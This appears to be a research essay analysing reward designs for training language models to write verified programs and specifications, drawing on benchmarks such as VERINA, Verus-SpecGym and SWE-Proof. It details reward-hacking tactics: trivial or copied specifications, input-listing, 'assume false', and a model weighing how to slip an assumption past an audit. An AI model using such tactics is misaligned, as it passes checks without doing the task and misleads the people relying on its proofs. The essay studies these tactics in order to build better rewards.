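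Partial credit makes it more worthwhile to guess the test inputs. By default, the pipeline asks for five inputs per method and three wrong outputs for each. If all fifteen tests survive filtering, a clause that gives the correct answer for one tested input rejects three of them and adds 0.10 to the reward of a verified specification. A wrong guess doesn't lower the reward as long as the clause is true and Dafny can prove it. A model is unlikely to guess [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], but the empty array is an obvious choice, as are 0 and 1 for a method that takes a number. The tests also stay the same for all 20 passes through the data, so a lucky guess can earn the reward again.

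The proofs can also be lists. For [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], an invariant could list the value of m at each step of the loop (3, 3, 4, 4, 5) without referring to maxima. This saves little work for Max, where the general invariants are simple, but it could save a lot for a greatest common divisor, where the general proof may need lemmas about divisibility.

There is no evidence yet that spectests lead models to write such lists. Huang and colleagues print one specification from their spectest model, for findItem, and it is a general rule. The closest case is the subset model's clause about a match in the first position, but that clause is a rule for a special case rather than a memorized answer, and that model was not trained with spectests. The risk would be greater if the prompt included sample inputs and outputs that the reward also used, since that would closely resemble the train puzzles.

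### Choosing tests and combining rewards

The simplest way to detect listing is to keep some of each training program's tests out of the reward and compare the rejection rates on the rewarded and held-out tests. The tests must be split by input. If two wrong outputs for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] are in the reward and a third is held out, a clause that gives the answer for that array rejects all three. Huang and colleagues' evaluation on other programs is also a useful check, because memorized training inputs can't explain an improvement there. However, a habit of listing common inputs could explain it if those programs' tests use the same inputs.

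Fresh tests would remove most of the incentive. Renaming works for the train puzzles because a correct rule doesn't depend on names. Few programs have such a symmetry, but running a deterministic program on a new input and changing its output gives a new spectest. Random inputs would often miss edge cases such as the empty array, so it makes sense to keep the fixed tests too. The extra computation seems manageable because running spectests took about 28% of the Dafny time in Huang and colleagues' reward scoring, roughly half as much as verification.

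Adding several of the table's scores can reward the wrong specification. Suppose the reward keeps *SpecRL*'s 0.50 for an output that compiles and verifies, then adds 0.25 times the rejection rate and another 0.25 for the equivalence score. A specification with the impossible precondition "a.Length < 0" gets 0.75. A specification that correctly describes Max for every non-empty array but lacks only the clause about empty ones rejects three of the four spectests and gets about 0.69.

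A better reward would give the equivalence bonus only to specifications that reject every spectest, including fresh ones. The impossible precondition would then get 0.50, and the two-array list would lose the bonus as soon as a fresh test used another array. The copied function would still get the full reward of 1, because it gives the right answer for every new input. To discourage copying, the reward would also have to check whether Dafny can derive facts that callers need, such as m being at least a[0], from the specification alone, without extra lemmas. Someone would have to choose those facts, which brings back part of the work of writing a reference.

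## What happens when the model also writes the program?

Completeness is worth rewarding when the model has to describe a program that it cannot change. Suppose instead that the model receives only a request to sort a list of integers, and writes the program, specification and proof itself. It could answer with this:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures b == a
{
  b := a;
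}
```

The method returns its input unchanged, and the postcondition guarantees that. Dafny accepts it without proof annotations. The specification allows one output for each input and the program returns it, so the pair is sound and complete and earns the equivalence score. Spectests don't expose the problem, because they take their correct answers from the program. For [3, 1, 2] the program returns [3, 1, 2], so a spectest could use [1, 2, 3] as the wrong output, and the specification would earn credit for rejecting the sorted list.

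An honest answer has much more to prove. A good specification of sorting guarantees ascending order and the same elements as the input, with the same number of copies of each:

```
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

These clauses determine the output, but to confirm that, Dafny would probably need an inductive lemma as well as the invariants for the sorting loop. If the equivalence score is the reward, and a group of eight answers contains the unchanged-input answer and seven honest attempts that each lack one proof, only the unchanged-input answer gets a positive advantage. Training then pushes the model away from sorting.

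Even without training, a milder problem appeared in tests by Zeng and colleagues, where GPT-5 often earned the equivalence score by writing a simpler program than the task required. Comparing the model's program with its specification can't detect this, because neither has to match the request. Detecting it requires information about the request, which could come from tests, a reference specification that the model can't see, or the original description.

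### Tests that belong to the task

A test of intent records what the task's author considers a right or wrong output, regardless of what the model's program does. For sorting, the input could be [3, 1, 2], with [1, 2, 3] as the correct output and [3, 1, 2] and [1, 2] as wrong ones. The grader runs the program on the input and separately checks the specification against all three outputs. With suitable annotations, Dafny can accept every pair in this table:

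| Program | Postcondition | Program returns [1, 2, 3] | Specification accepts [1, 2, 3] | Wrong outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| returns its input | output equals input | no | no | 1/2 |
| returns its input | same length | no | yes | 1/2 |
| really sorts | same length | yes | yes | 1/2 |
| really sorts | ascending, same elements | yes | yes | 2/2 |

The program and the specification need separate scores because either can be right when the other is wrong. A program that sorts correctly would pass tests of the program alone, even if its specification guaranteed only the length of the output. Testing only the specification would give the same score to a program that never sorts anything but has that same specification.

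Preconditions need their own tests. If the model adds "requires |a| <= 1", a method that returns its input unchanged sorts every list the precondition allows, so Dafny accepts it with the full sorting postcondition. A test that the precondition allows [3, 1, 2] catches this.

The model also must not see all the tests, or it could list their answers in the specification. *Verus-SpecGym* shows the model three sample tests, all showing behaviour the specification should accept, and hides the rest. Its problems come from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors can "hack" a rival's solution by submitting an input meant to break it. If Codeforces rejects that input as invalid, the precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid and the solution gives a wrong answer, the postcondition should reject that answer.

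These wrong answers come from solutions that had passed the official tests, so they can reveal subtle gaps in a specification. Codeforces also judges answers with its own program, which can handle problems that have several correct answers.

To build the tests in *CodeSpecBench*, Chen, Dai and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose inputs for 2,347 LeetCode problems. An online judge separated valid inputs from invalid ones and supplied the correct outputs, while faulty solutions written by other models supplied the wrong outputs. An output counted as wrong if it differed from the judge's, so a test could have penalized a specification for accepting a different but correct answer. They therefore left out 147 problems that appeared to have several correct answers.

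### How well models write specifications from descriptions

Two other benchmarks rely more on proofs. In VERINA, Ye and colleagues first try to prove how the model's specification relates to a reference, and use tests only when the provers fail. A typical task has five positive tests and twelve negative ones.

Yang and colleagues have models write specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant, for 164 short Python problems. The models see each problem's description and a working program. To show that a specification accepts a correct output, a language model has to prove it in Rocq.

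| Benchmark | Language of the specifications | Tasks | Best model | Specifications that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Lean | 189 | o3 | 52.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, single functions | Python | 2,347 | GPT-5-mini | 48.6% |
| Chen and colleagues, whole repositories | Python | 500 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 20.2% |
| *Verus-SpecGym* | Verus | 581 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8% |
| Yang and colleagues | Rocq | 164 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 28.05% |

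The percentages are not comparable across rows. In *Verus-SpecGym*, for example, the models worked as agents that could run Verus and revise their specifications for up to 75 minutes per problem. The models date from 2025 and the first half of 2026, so current models would probably do better.

Writing a correct program was much easier than specifying it. On the single functions, Claude 4.5 Sonnet solved 91.3% of the problems but wrote passing specifications for only 41.8%. *Verus-SpecGym* makes a similar comparison on 187 problems that GPT-5.3-Codex had specified incorrectly. The model solved 153 of them in Python. An end-to-end reward that tested only the program would therefore miss many bad specifications.

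Chen and colleagues conclude that models tend to write specifications that are too loose. On single functions, GPT-5-mini's specifications accepted all the valid behaviour for 81.9% of problems but rejected all the invalid behaviour for only 61.6%. Most of the other models showed the same pattern.

That conclusion needs qualifying, because the invalid tests include invalid inputs as well as wrong outputs. A precondition that allows invalid inputs makes a specification stronger, not weaker, since the program then has to meet the postcondition on more inputs. A correct program may therefore fail to verify. Some of these failures would also disappear in a typed language. Of the invalid inputs that Chen and colleagues analysed, 39.2% had the wrong type or format, such as text in place of a number.

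*Verus-SpecGym* reports the two kinds of test separately. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's specifications accepted 87.8% of correct outputs and rejected 76.6% of wrong ones, so its postconditions do lean towards being too weak. Gemini 3.1 Pro's two rates were almost equal, at 89.2% and 89.1%. In one case, Gemini described a union of intervals in such a complicated way that its postcondition rejected valid answers, while Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded with a simpler description.

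The repository tasks seem to show the opposite tendency. Each is based on a reported bug in a real Python project. The specification should accept the program's behaviour after the fix and reject its earlier behaviour. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's specifications accepted all the valid behaviour for 37.4% of the bugs and rejected all the invalid behaviour for 57.2%.

But many of the failures had little to do with the content of the specification. Missing imports and similar problems accounted for 33.4% of Claude's classified failures, compared with 18.7% for overly restrictive conditions. For 198 of the bugs, Chen and colleagues supplied the code that connects a specification to the project and had the models write only the conditions. With this change, GPT-5-mini's success rate rose from 24.2% to 59.6%.

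The Rocq results are better evidence about proving than about the strength of the specifications. Of Gemini's 164 specifications, 128 compiled, 100 passed their first positive test and 46 passed all of them. None of the 46 was proved too weak on the negative tests, but the check for weakness is lenient. A language model first judges whether the specification accepts a wrong output, and attempts a proof only if it judges that it does.

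The positive tests, by contrast, are very demanding, because each problem has an average of 756 and each test needs a proof. When Gemini tried to prove the same tests for expert-written specifications, only 50 of the 164 passed, so its own score of 46 is close to the highest this method could have shown.

### A reference specification the model cannot see

VERINA's end-to-end task requires a proof that the model's program satisfies a reference specification that the model doesn't see when it writes the program. The program that returns its input unchanged fails this requirement, whatever specification the model writes for it, because no one can prove that it sorts.

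Ye and colleagues found that o3 got both the program and the specification right on 41.2% of tasks, but neither o3 nor o4-mini got the program, specification and proof all right on more than 3.2%. A reward for getting all three right would be sparse, like the equivalence score. Newer models would earn it more often, but it would still depend heavily on their skill at proving.

This proof also does not score the model's own specification. A model that always wrote "ensures true" would lose no reward as long as its program satisfied the reference. Ye and colleagues therefore score the specification separately, by comparing it with the reference in both directions.

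That comparison has the same weaknesses as when the program was fixed, including errors in the references and equivalences the prover fails to prove. Yang and colleagues found 29 problems for which both an expert's and a model's specification had passed their tests. Their prover established that the two were equivalent for only nine. For three more, it proved one direction of the equivalence, and manual inspection showed that those specifications were also equivalent.

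### Translating the specification back into words

Most requests come with a description but no tests or reference specification. *Clover*, an early system built around GPT-4, uses the description to check a program and its Dafny specification. It compares each pair of the three in both directions, usually by having GPT-4 rebuild one from the other.

For the unchanged-input program and a description that asks for a sorted list, the checks would go roughly like this:

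| From | To | How *Clover* checks | Unchanged-input answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| program | specification | Dafny verifies the program | passes |
| specification | program | rebuild the program, compare outputs on sample inputs | passes |
| specification | description | rebuild the description, have a model compare the texts | fails |
| description | specification | rebuild the specification, compare the two formally | fails |
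| program | description | rebuild the description, have a model compare the texts | fails |
| description | program | rebuild the program, compare outputs on sample inputs | fails |

The description has to come from the user, because every failure involves it. If the model had also written the description, it could have written "returns the list unchanged", and all six checks would pass.

*Clover* found real errors this way, including the mismatches between descriptions and preconditions in expert-written programs. But rebuilding a program from a specification can hide weaknesses in the specification. Given a method called Sort that guarantees only ascending order, a language model would probably write a normal sorting routine, because it can guess what the method is for. The rebuilt program would match the original even though returning an empty list would also satisfy the specification.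 Zeng and colleagues face the same risk when they translate a specification into Python and run it on LeetCode's tests. A program written to do as little as the specification allows would expose these weaknesses better.

Comparing texts also has a weakness, because language models overlook errors. In *Verus-SpecGym*, GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that compiled but had failed at least one test. It accepted 49 of them (25.7%). Users are better judges of what they intended, but they can't review every output in a training run.

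Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, combine a language model with fixed rules. Their system, VeriGen-C, turns a description into a C program with a specification, then checks the pair with the verifier Frama-C. If verification fails, VeriGen-C diagnoses the problem and tries to repair the specification and proof annotations. It may also change the program, but only after repeated failures and some evidence that the program's structure is blocking the proof.

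A verified specification then goes through a requirement check. A simple filter first removes any specification that covers only matters such as memory safety. A language model then splits the description into separate requirements and marks each as covered, missing, contradicted or ambiguous, citing the relevant part of the specification. Fixed rules turn these marks into a decision. Wang, Sun and colleagues also tested a version that skips the diagnosis and rewrites the program and specification together after every failure.

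| Tasks | Full system: verified → accepted | Without diagnosis: verified → accepted |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval-X (164) | 95 → 73 | 80 → 39 |
| FM-Bench (70) | 61 → 56 | 58 → 9 |
| LiveCodeBench Lite (201) | 142 → 118 | 128 → 54 |

On FM-Bench, the two versions verified almost the same number of programs, but 46 of the 58 verified specifications from the version without diagnosis contained nothing specific about what the program should do. The repair loop stops when the verifier accepts, and weakening the specification is one way to make that happen. A verification reward creates a similar incentive. No training took place here, so a model can drift towards weak specifications within a single task.

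An expert labelled all 298 verified specifications without seeing the requirement check's decisions, and the two agreed on whether to accept 290 of them. In four of the other eight cases, the check had accepted a specification that contradicted the description, which is the kind of error the unchanged-input answer would need. Four in 298 is a low rate for an evaluation, but reinforcement learning could make such cases more common if it rewarded them.

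The standard for acceptance is also low, since a specification can pass if it covers a single branch of the required behaviour. A sorting specification that guarantees ascending order but not the same elements would probably pass, although a program that fills the array with zeros satisfies it. Wang, Sun and colleagues state that an accepted specification may capture only part of the requirement. If the check were used as a reward, it would need to score fuller coverage higher, or training would not encourage the model to cover more than one branch.

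### Exercises that nobody requested

Sometimes a specification has no request to match. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) train a model to write verified Rust programs, using specifications that another model invents as exercises. They choose these specifications by difficulty.

Wilf and colleagues begin with a set of existing specifications, and the model in training tries to solve each one several times. They label each specification easy, medium or hard based on the share of attempts that Verus accepts, or impossible if every attempt fails. They then show a sample of these labeled specifications to the model that invents new ones and ask it for one at a chosen difficulty. They discard duplicates and check that each new specification is valid, using a form of Verus that ignores the program body. Those that pass are added to the collection for the next round.

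This process doesn't check whether anyone would want the resulting program. The specification "the output equals the input" is a good exercise if nobody asked for a sorted list. "Ensures true" would also pass the validity check, but the model would solve it every time, so it would count as easy. A specification that no program can satisfy gets the same label as one that is too hard for the current model.

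This matters little when a model practices programming and proving, because it can't change the specification in the exercise. But these exercises can't teach a model to turn somebody's request into a specification.

### From evaluation to training

The benchmarks by Ye and colleagues, Chen and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, along with *Verus-SpecGym*, use their tests only to evaluate models. The SAFE system used such tests to select the specifications in its training data, but not as a reward. *Clover* and VeriGen-C check finished answers without training the model that wrote them.

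*Re:Form* uses comparison with a reference as a training reward for specifications of fixed programs, and StepFun-Formalizer and AIProver use it for mathematical statements. *Re:Form*'s references describe what existing programs do, so they represent a user's intent only if those programs do what the user wanted. *FormaRL*, which also deals with mathematical statements, includes a language model's judgement of faithfulness in its reward. *Propose, Solve, Verify* trains on programs that Verus accepts and uses no outside statement of intent.

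Tests of intent look like the easiest of these signals to turn into an end-to-end reward. Contest sites already have many problems that come with tests, and running a test takes much less time than proving an equivalence. The reward could require that Dafny accept the answer, that the program pass the hidden tests, and that the specification accept every valid input and correct output. The rest of the reward could depend on the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects. The unchanged-input answer would then earn nothing.

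Copying would remain a problem, and it is easier when the model writes both the program and the specification. The model could define a recursive sorting function, call it from the program, and specify that the output equals the function's result. The proof would then add nothing to the hidden tests, because any bug the tests missed would be in both the program and the specification.

Ye and colleagues gave models a correct program, asked for a specification, and checked for this kind of copying. They found none. They had instructed the models to constrain the program's behaviour and not to replicate its code, and no reward favoured copying.

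## Is it better to give the model a fixed specification?

If a model has to return a given specification unchanged, it can't make its proof easier by specifying less. Ma and colleagues use tasks of this kind and reward the model for how much of the proof succeeds. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors and resubmit, and its best submission counts.

### Partial credit for partial proofs

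When Dafny rejects a program, it lists the proof obligations it could not prove. Ma and colleagues sort these into postconditions, preconditions, safety conditions such as array bounds, loop invariants, and termination. Before the model starts, they count the obligations N in each category c that the specification itself creates. If the verifier reports e failures in a category, the obligation ratio Ω is:

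```
r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c
Ω   = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c
```

The sums cover only categories with at least one obligation. When the model writes the program, postconditions have a weight w of 1, preconditions and safety 0.5, and the other two 0.25. Because the counts are fixed in advance, a model gains nothing by adding an easy invariant such as "true".

The audit compares the submitted specification with the original and looks for devices such as "assume false". The score is Ω, minus 1 if the specification has changed, minus 3 if the program assumes something it should have proved, plus 2 if the program verifies and passes the audit.

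| Submission | Score |
|---|---|
| verified, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| unfinished proof, specification unchanged | 0 to 1 |
| verified with an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| nothing submitted | −1.5 |
| an obligation assumed instead of proved | −2 or less |

An answer that alters the specification to get a proof can at best tie with an honest attempt that proves nothing. Suppose that in a group of eight answers for Max, two weaken the specification until it verifies, and six keep the full specification but lack the invariant about membership. If only the three postconditions count as obligations, the six honest attempts prove two of them and score 0.67, while the weakened answers score 1 − 1 = 0. The honest attempts get an advantage of +0.58 and the weakened ones −1.73. The result is the opposite when a model writes its own specification and is rewarded only for verification.

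But the partial credit is only a rough guide to progress. In one printed episode, the task is to find two numbers in an unsorted array that add up to a target. The model's first program used a method that works only on sorted arrays, yet its obligation ratio was 1. Its last program used a correct method but lacked loop invariants, and scored 0.67. Dafny assumes a loop's invariants when it checks the code after the loop, even if it has failed to prove them, so the first program's false invariants made its postconditions appear proved. The failed invariants did not lower the ratio because the model had added them itself, and they were not among the obligations counted in advance. By the same logic, a model that cannot solve a task could write "invariant false" and earn full partial credit, though never the bonus for verifying.

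### Results with a fixed specification

Ma and colleagues used DafnyBench, a collection of programs written by people, to compare several ways of training their largest model, a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters. The table gives the share of held-out tasks on which the final submission passed both the verifier and the audit.

| Training | Writes only the annotations | Writes the program and annotations |
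|---|---|---|
| none | 67.4% | 66.1% |
| fine-tuning on reference solutions | 60.9% | 53.2% |
| 1 for an honest proof, otherwise 0 | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| graded score | 76.7% | 93.5% |

On the 124 tasks in the last column, training with the graded score produced 116 verified programs, and training with the binary reward produced 88. That gap is too large to be chance in the evaluation, though each figure comes from one training run and from the checkpoint that did best on the held-out tasks. Ma and colleagues attribute the gap to groups in which every attempt fails, because the model learns nothing from them under a binary reward. The model started at about the same success rate on both kinds of task, so the average failure rate cannot explain why partial credit helped so much more with whole programs.

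The 93.5% also includes help from a second model that re-annotates each submission. This model was trained only to write annotations and then frozen. Without its help, the figure was 88.7%. Under the same conditions, Claude Opus 4.7 verified 97.6%.

On SWE-Proof, a set of tasks based on real bug reports, the share of verified programs rose from 56.3% to 100%. The held-out set reportedly has 109 tasks, but no whole number of successes out of 109 gives 56.3%, while 18 out of 32 does. The evaluation may therefore have covered only some of the tasks, which would make the 100% less certain.

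These experiments do not measure the benefit of fixing the specification, because the binary run fixed it too. Early in training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit, depending on model size, and for the 35B model the share later fell to nearly zero. Some of these failures were changes to code the model was supposed to leave alone, rather than attempts to weaken a specification.

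A fixed specification can also be wrong. One DafnyBench task requires a method to return an integer whose square lies strictly between x and y whenever y exceeds x by more than 2. No such integer exists for 4 and 8, so no method body could have earned the reward honestly. The model identified the problem and wrote "assume false", which Dafny accepted and the audit scored at −3. On its next turn, the model considered whether a differently worded assumption would pass the audit.

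### Weak specifications that the model did not write

Max Tan's MIT thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, shows what can happen when the fixed specifications are too weak. Tan trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on 618 programming problems, each with a description and a Dafny specification. An output received a reward of 1 if it verified, 0.1 if it only compiled, and 0 if it changed a precondition or postcondition or used a forbidden shortcut.

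The average reward on 265 held-out problems rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. The reward included some credit for compiling, so the share of programs that verified at that point was between 53% and 58%. Tan then read the outputs logged during training for five held-out problems and found that the model was exploiting the specifications it had been given.

One problem, Cowbell Packing, had a single postcondition, `ensures result >= 0`. This specification was so weak as written that the model's program could satisfy it by returning 0 for every input, without the model having to weaken it.

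In the Farm-area problem, the specification contained the answer. Leaving out the preconditions and a redundant postcondition, the model's solution was:

```
function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int
{ a * b - a - b + 1 }

method solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}
```

Tan classes both as specification hacking. The Cowbell program is useless, but the Farm-area program returns exactly what its specification demands, and a user might be happy with it. It is still a poor training exercise, because the model only has to call a function it can see. This is the reverse of a specification that copies its implementation. Making the function verification-only ("ghost") would prevent the call, but the model could still retype the formula.

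Five problems are too few to show how much of the 58.1% came from such tasks, but the source of the specifications makes more such tasks likely. The problems come from a collection that Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) describe in *A benchmark for vericoding*, which Tan coauthored. Language models wrote these specifications from ordinary programming problems, and a manual check of translated specifications in the collection found a handful with trivial solutions. Bursuc and colleagues deliberately kept incomplete and inconsistent specifications because repairing them is part of verification. That makes sense for a benchmark, but a training run that uses those specifications unchanged will reward any solution they allow.

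### What happened after filtering

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate every Dafny task in the collection from 0 to 3 for difficulty, for how faithfully the specification matched the description, and for how much of the solution it gave away. Tan kept the nontrivial tasks whose specifications were faithful and gave away little of the solution, which reduced the 2,334 tasks to 1,149. This filter kept 29% of the tasks from the original source and 66% of those from DafnyBench.

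On the filtered tasks, the 7B model's held-out reward rose from 0.3% to 24.7%, then fell to 9.7% by the end of training. The drop from 58.1% does not measure how much the first model had exploited weak specifications, because the filter also removed easy tasks, and the sources and output format changed.

The filtered reward is more trustworthy but harder to learn from. If a model succeeds on 0.3% of its attempts, about 98% of groups of eight attempts contain no success. Tan concludes that the choice of tasks is part of the reward function. This seems right, because removing a weak specification changes what the model is rewarded for, just as changing the reward formula does.

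A later run gave a 30B model up to four attempts at each task and showed it the verifier's errors after each failure. After training, the model produced verified programs for 31.1% of the held-out tasks, up from 5.4% before. The thesis compares this with the earlier 9.7%, but the model, reward and number of attempts all differ. The model also learned little about repair. Of 233 logged held-out attempts that began with a failure, only three ended in a verified program. In Ma and colleagues' DafnyBench run, which allowed more turns and gave partial credit for unfinished proofs, the model recovered from about 54% of failed first submissions late in training.

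### Strength measures as filters

If the specification is fixed, the measures from earlier sections are used to select tasks instead of to compute the reward. The equivalence score's second proof, that a specification allows only one output for each input, doesn't need a program, so it can run before training begins. Requiring this proof would exclude Cowbell Packing, whose specification allows both 0 and 1 as outputs for the same input because both are at least 0.

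*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* uses a version of this test to reject specifications before any code exists. In one example, the program must decide whether an array is a rotated sorted list. The draft specification required a "true" answer to be correct but put no condition on "false". Random testing found that the specification accepted both answers for [1, 2, 3], so a program that always returned "false" would have satisfied it. The same kind of testing found defects in about 10% of the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER.

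Filtering takes much less time than scoring every output. At the speeds Silva and colleagues measured, the one-output check would take just over an hour for 2,334 tasks, and their search for certificates would take about 34 hours. People could even review the specifications, which would take about 580 hours at the 15 minutes each that CLEVER's reviewers spent.

The measures still misjudge some specifications, though. Farm-area would pass because its specification is complete, and a good specification that allows several answers would fail. Dropping a good task does less harm than rewarding a bad specification, but the losses matter because Tan was left with only 919 training tasks.

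In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) combine many such checks. They started with 500 bug reports for Python projects, each with a known fix and tests. A language model wrote each specification after seeing the fix and the tests. The fixed code had to satisfy the specification, while the original buggy code and most mutants of the fixed code had to violate it. Other models tried to write wrong programs that would verify, and to find correct behaviour that the specification would forbid. Finally, the researchers checked for leakage by asking a model to reconstruct the fix from the specification, a kind of test that Farm-area would fail.

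Most of these checks require the right answer in advance. Even with that answer, some tasks have no suitable specification. When Ma, Mikek and colleagues applied the method to 266 larger tasks, 22 failed with every verifier, mostly because the change only renamed or moved code and so did not affect any value a specification could describe.

### What the verified program leaves unchecked

Another gap in the SWE-Proof tasks that Ma and colleagues use is that the verifier, Nagini, doesn't check the project's own code. It checks a small Python program that models the behaviour a bug fix should have. Ma and colleagues therefore ran a further experiment in which the model had to submit both a verified program and a patch for the real project, and they evaluated the patch with tests hidden from the model.

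The share of bugs fixed rose from 59.6% to 72.5%, and the share of verified programs rose from 76.1% to 88.1%. In the last evaluation, 95 of the 109 programs verified but only 79 patches passed, so in at least 16 cases the model proved its small program correct and still failed to fix the bug. The reward here also included the test results, so we can't credit the increase in bugs fixed to verification alone. In the run without the annotation helper, verification rose from 84.4% to 89.9%, but the share of bugs fixed showed no clear trend.

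A proof about the small program applies to the patch only if the two behave alike, and to the project only if the model's assumptions about the surrounding code are true. Tests catch some cases where these conditions fail, but not all. Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the tests for 85.0% of the 500 bugs. That share fell to 58.2% when Ma, Mikek and colleagues had other models search for inputs on which a patch and the official fix gave different results, although not every such difference is an error.

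### Where good specifications come from

When a good specification exists, it is better to give it to the model, because all of the training then goes into programming and proof. On SWE-Proof, Claude fixed about 95% of the bugs when given the checked specification, up from 85.0% without help. Part of that gain came from learning which functions to change, but that information alone raised the figure only to 88.2%.

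When Claude had to write its own specification first, it fixed no more bugs than it did without one. In a separate test, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other models. These results are the argument for training models to write specifications, since most software has none and a fixed one must be written before a model can be given it. *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement* (2026) illustrates the shortage even for self-contained programming problems. Its system translated 11,981 of them into Lean but produced specifications for only 6,842.

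However, rewarding stronger specifications might not fix the problems with Claude's. For the functions they covered, they were too weak only about 4% of the time. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was that they left out part of the behaviour the bug report called for, often because the fix involved functions that the specification never mentioned. The rewards in *Re:Form* and *SpecRL* start from a given program, so they don't teach a model to work out from a request which behaviour needs a specification.
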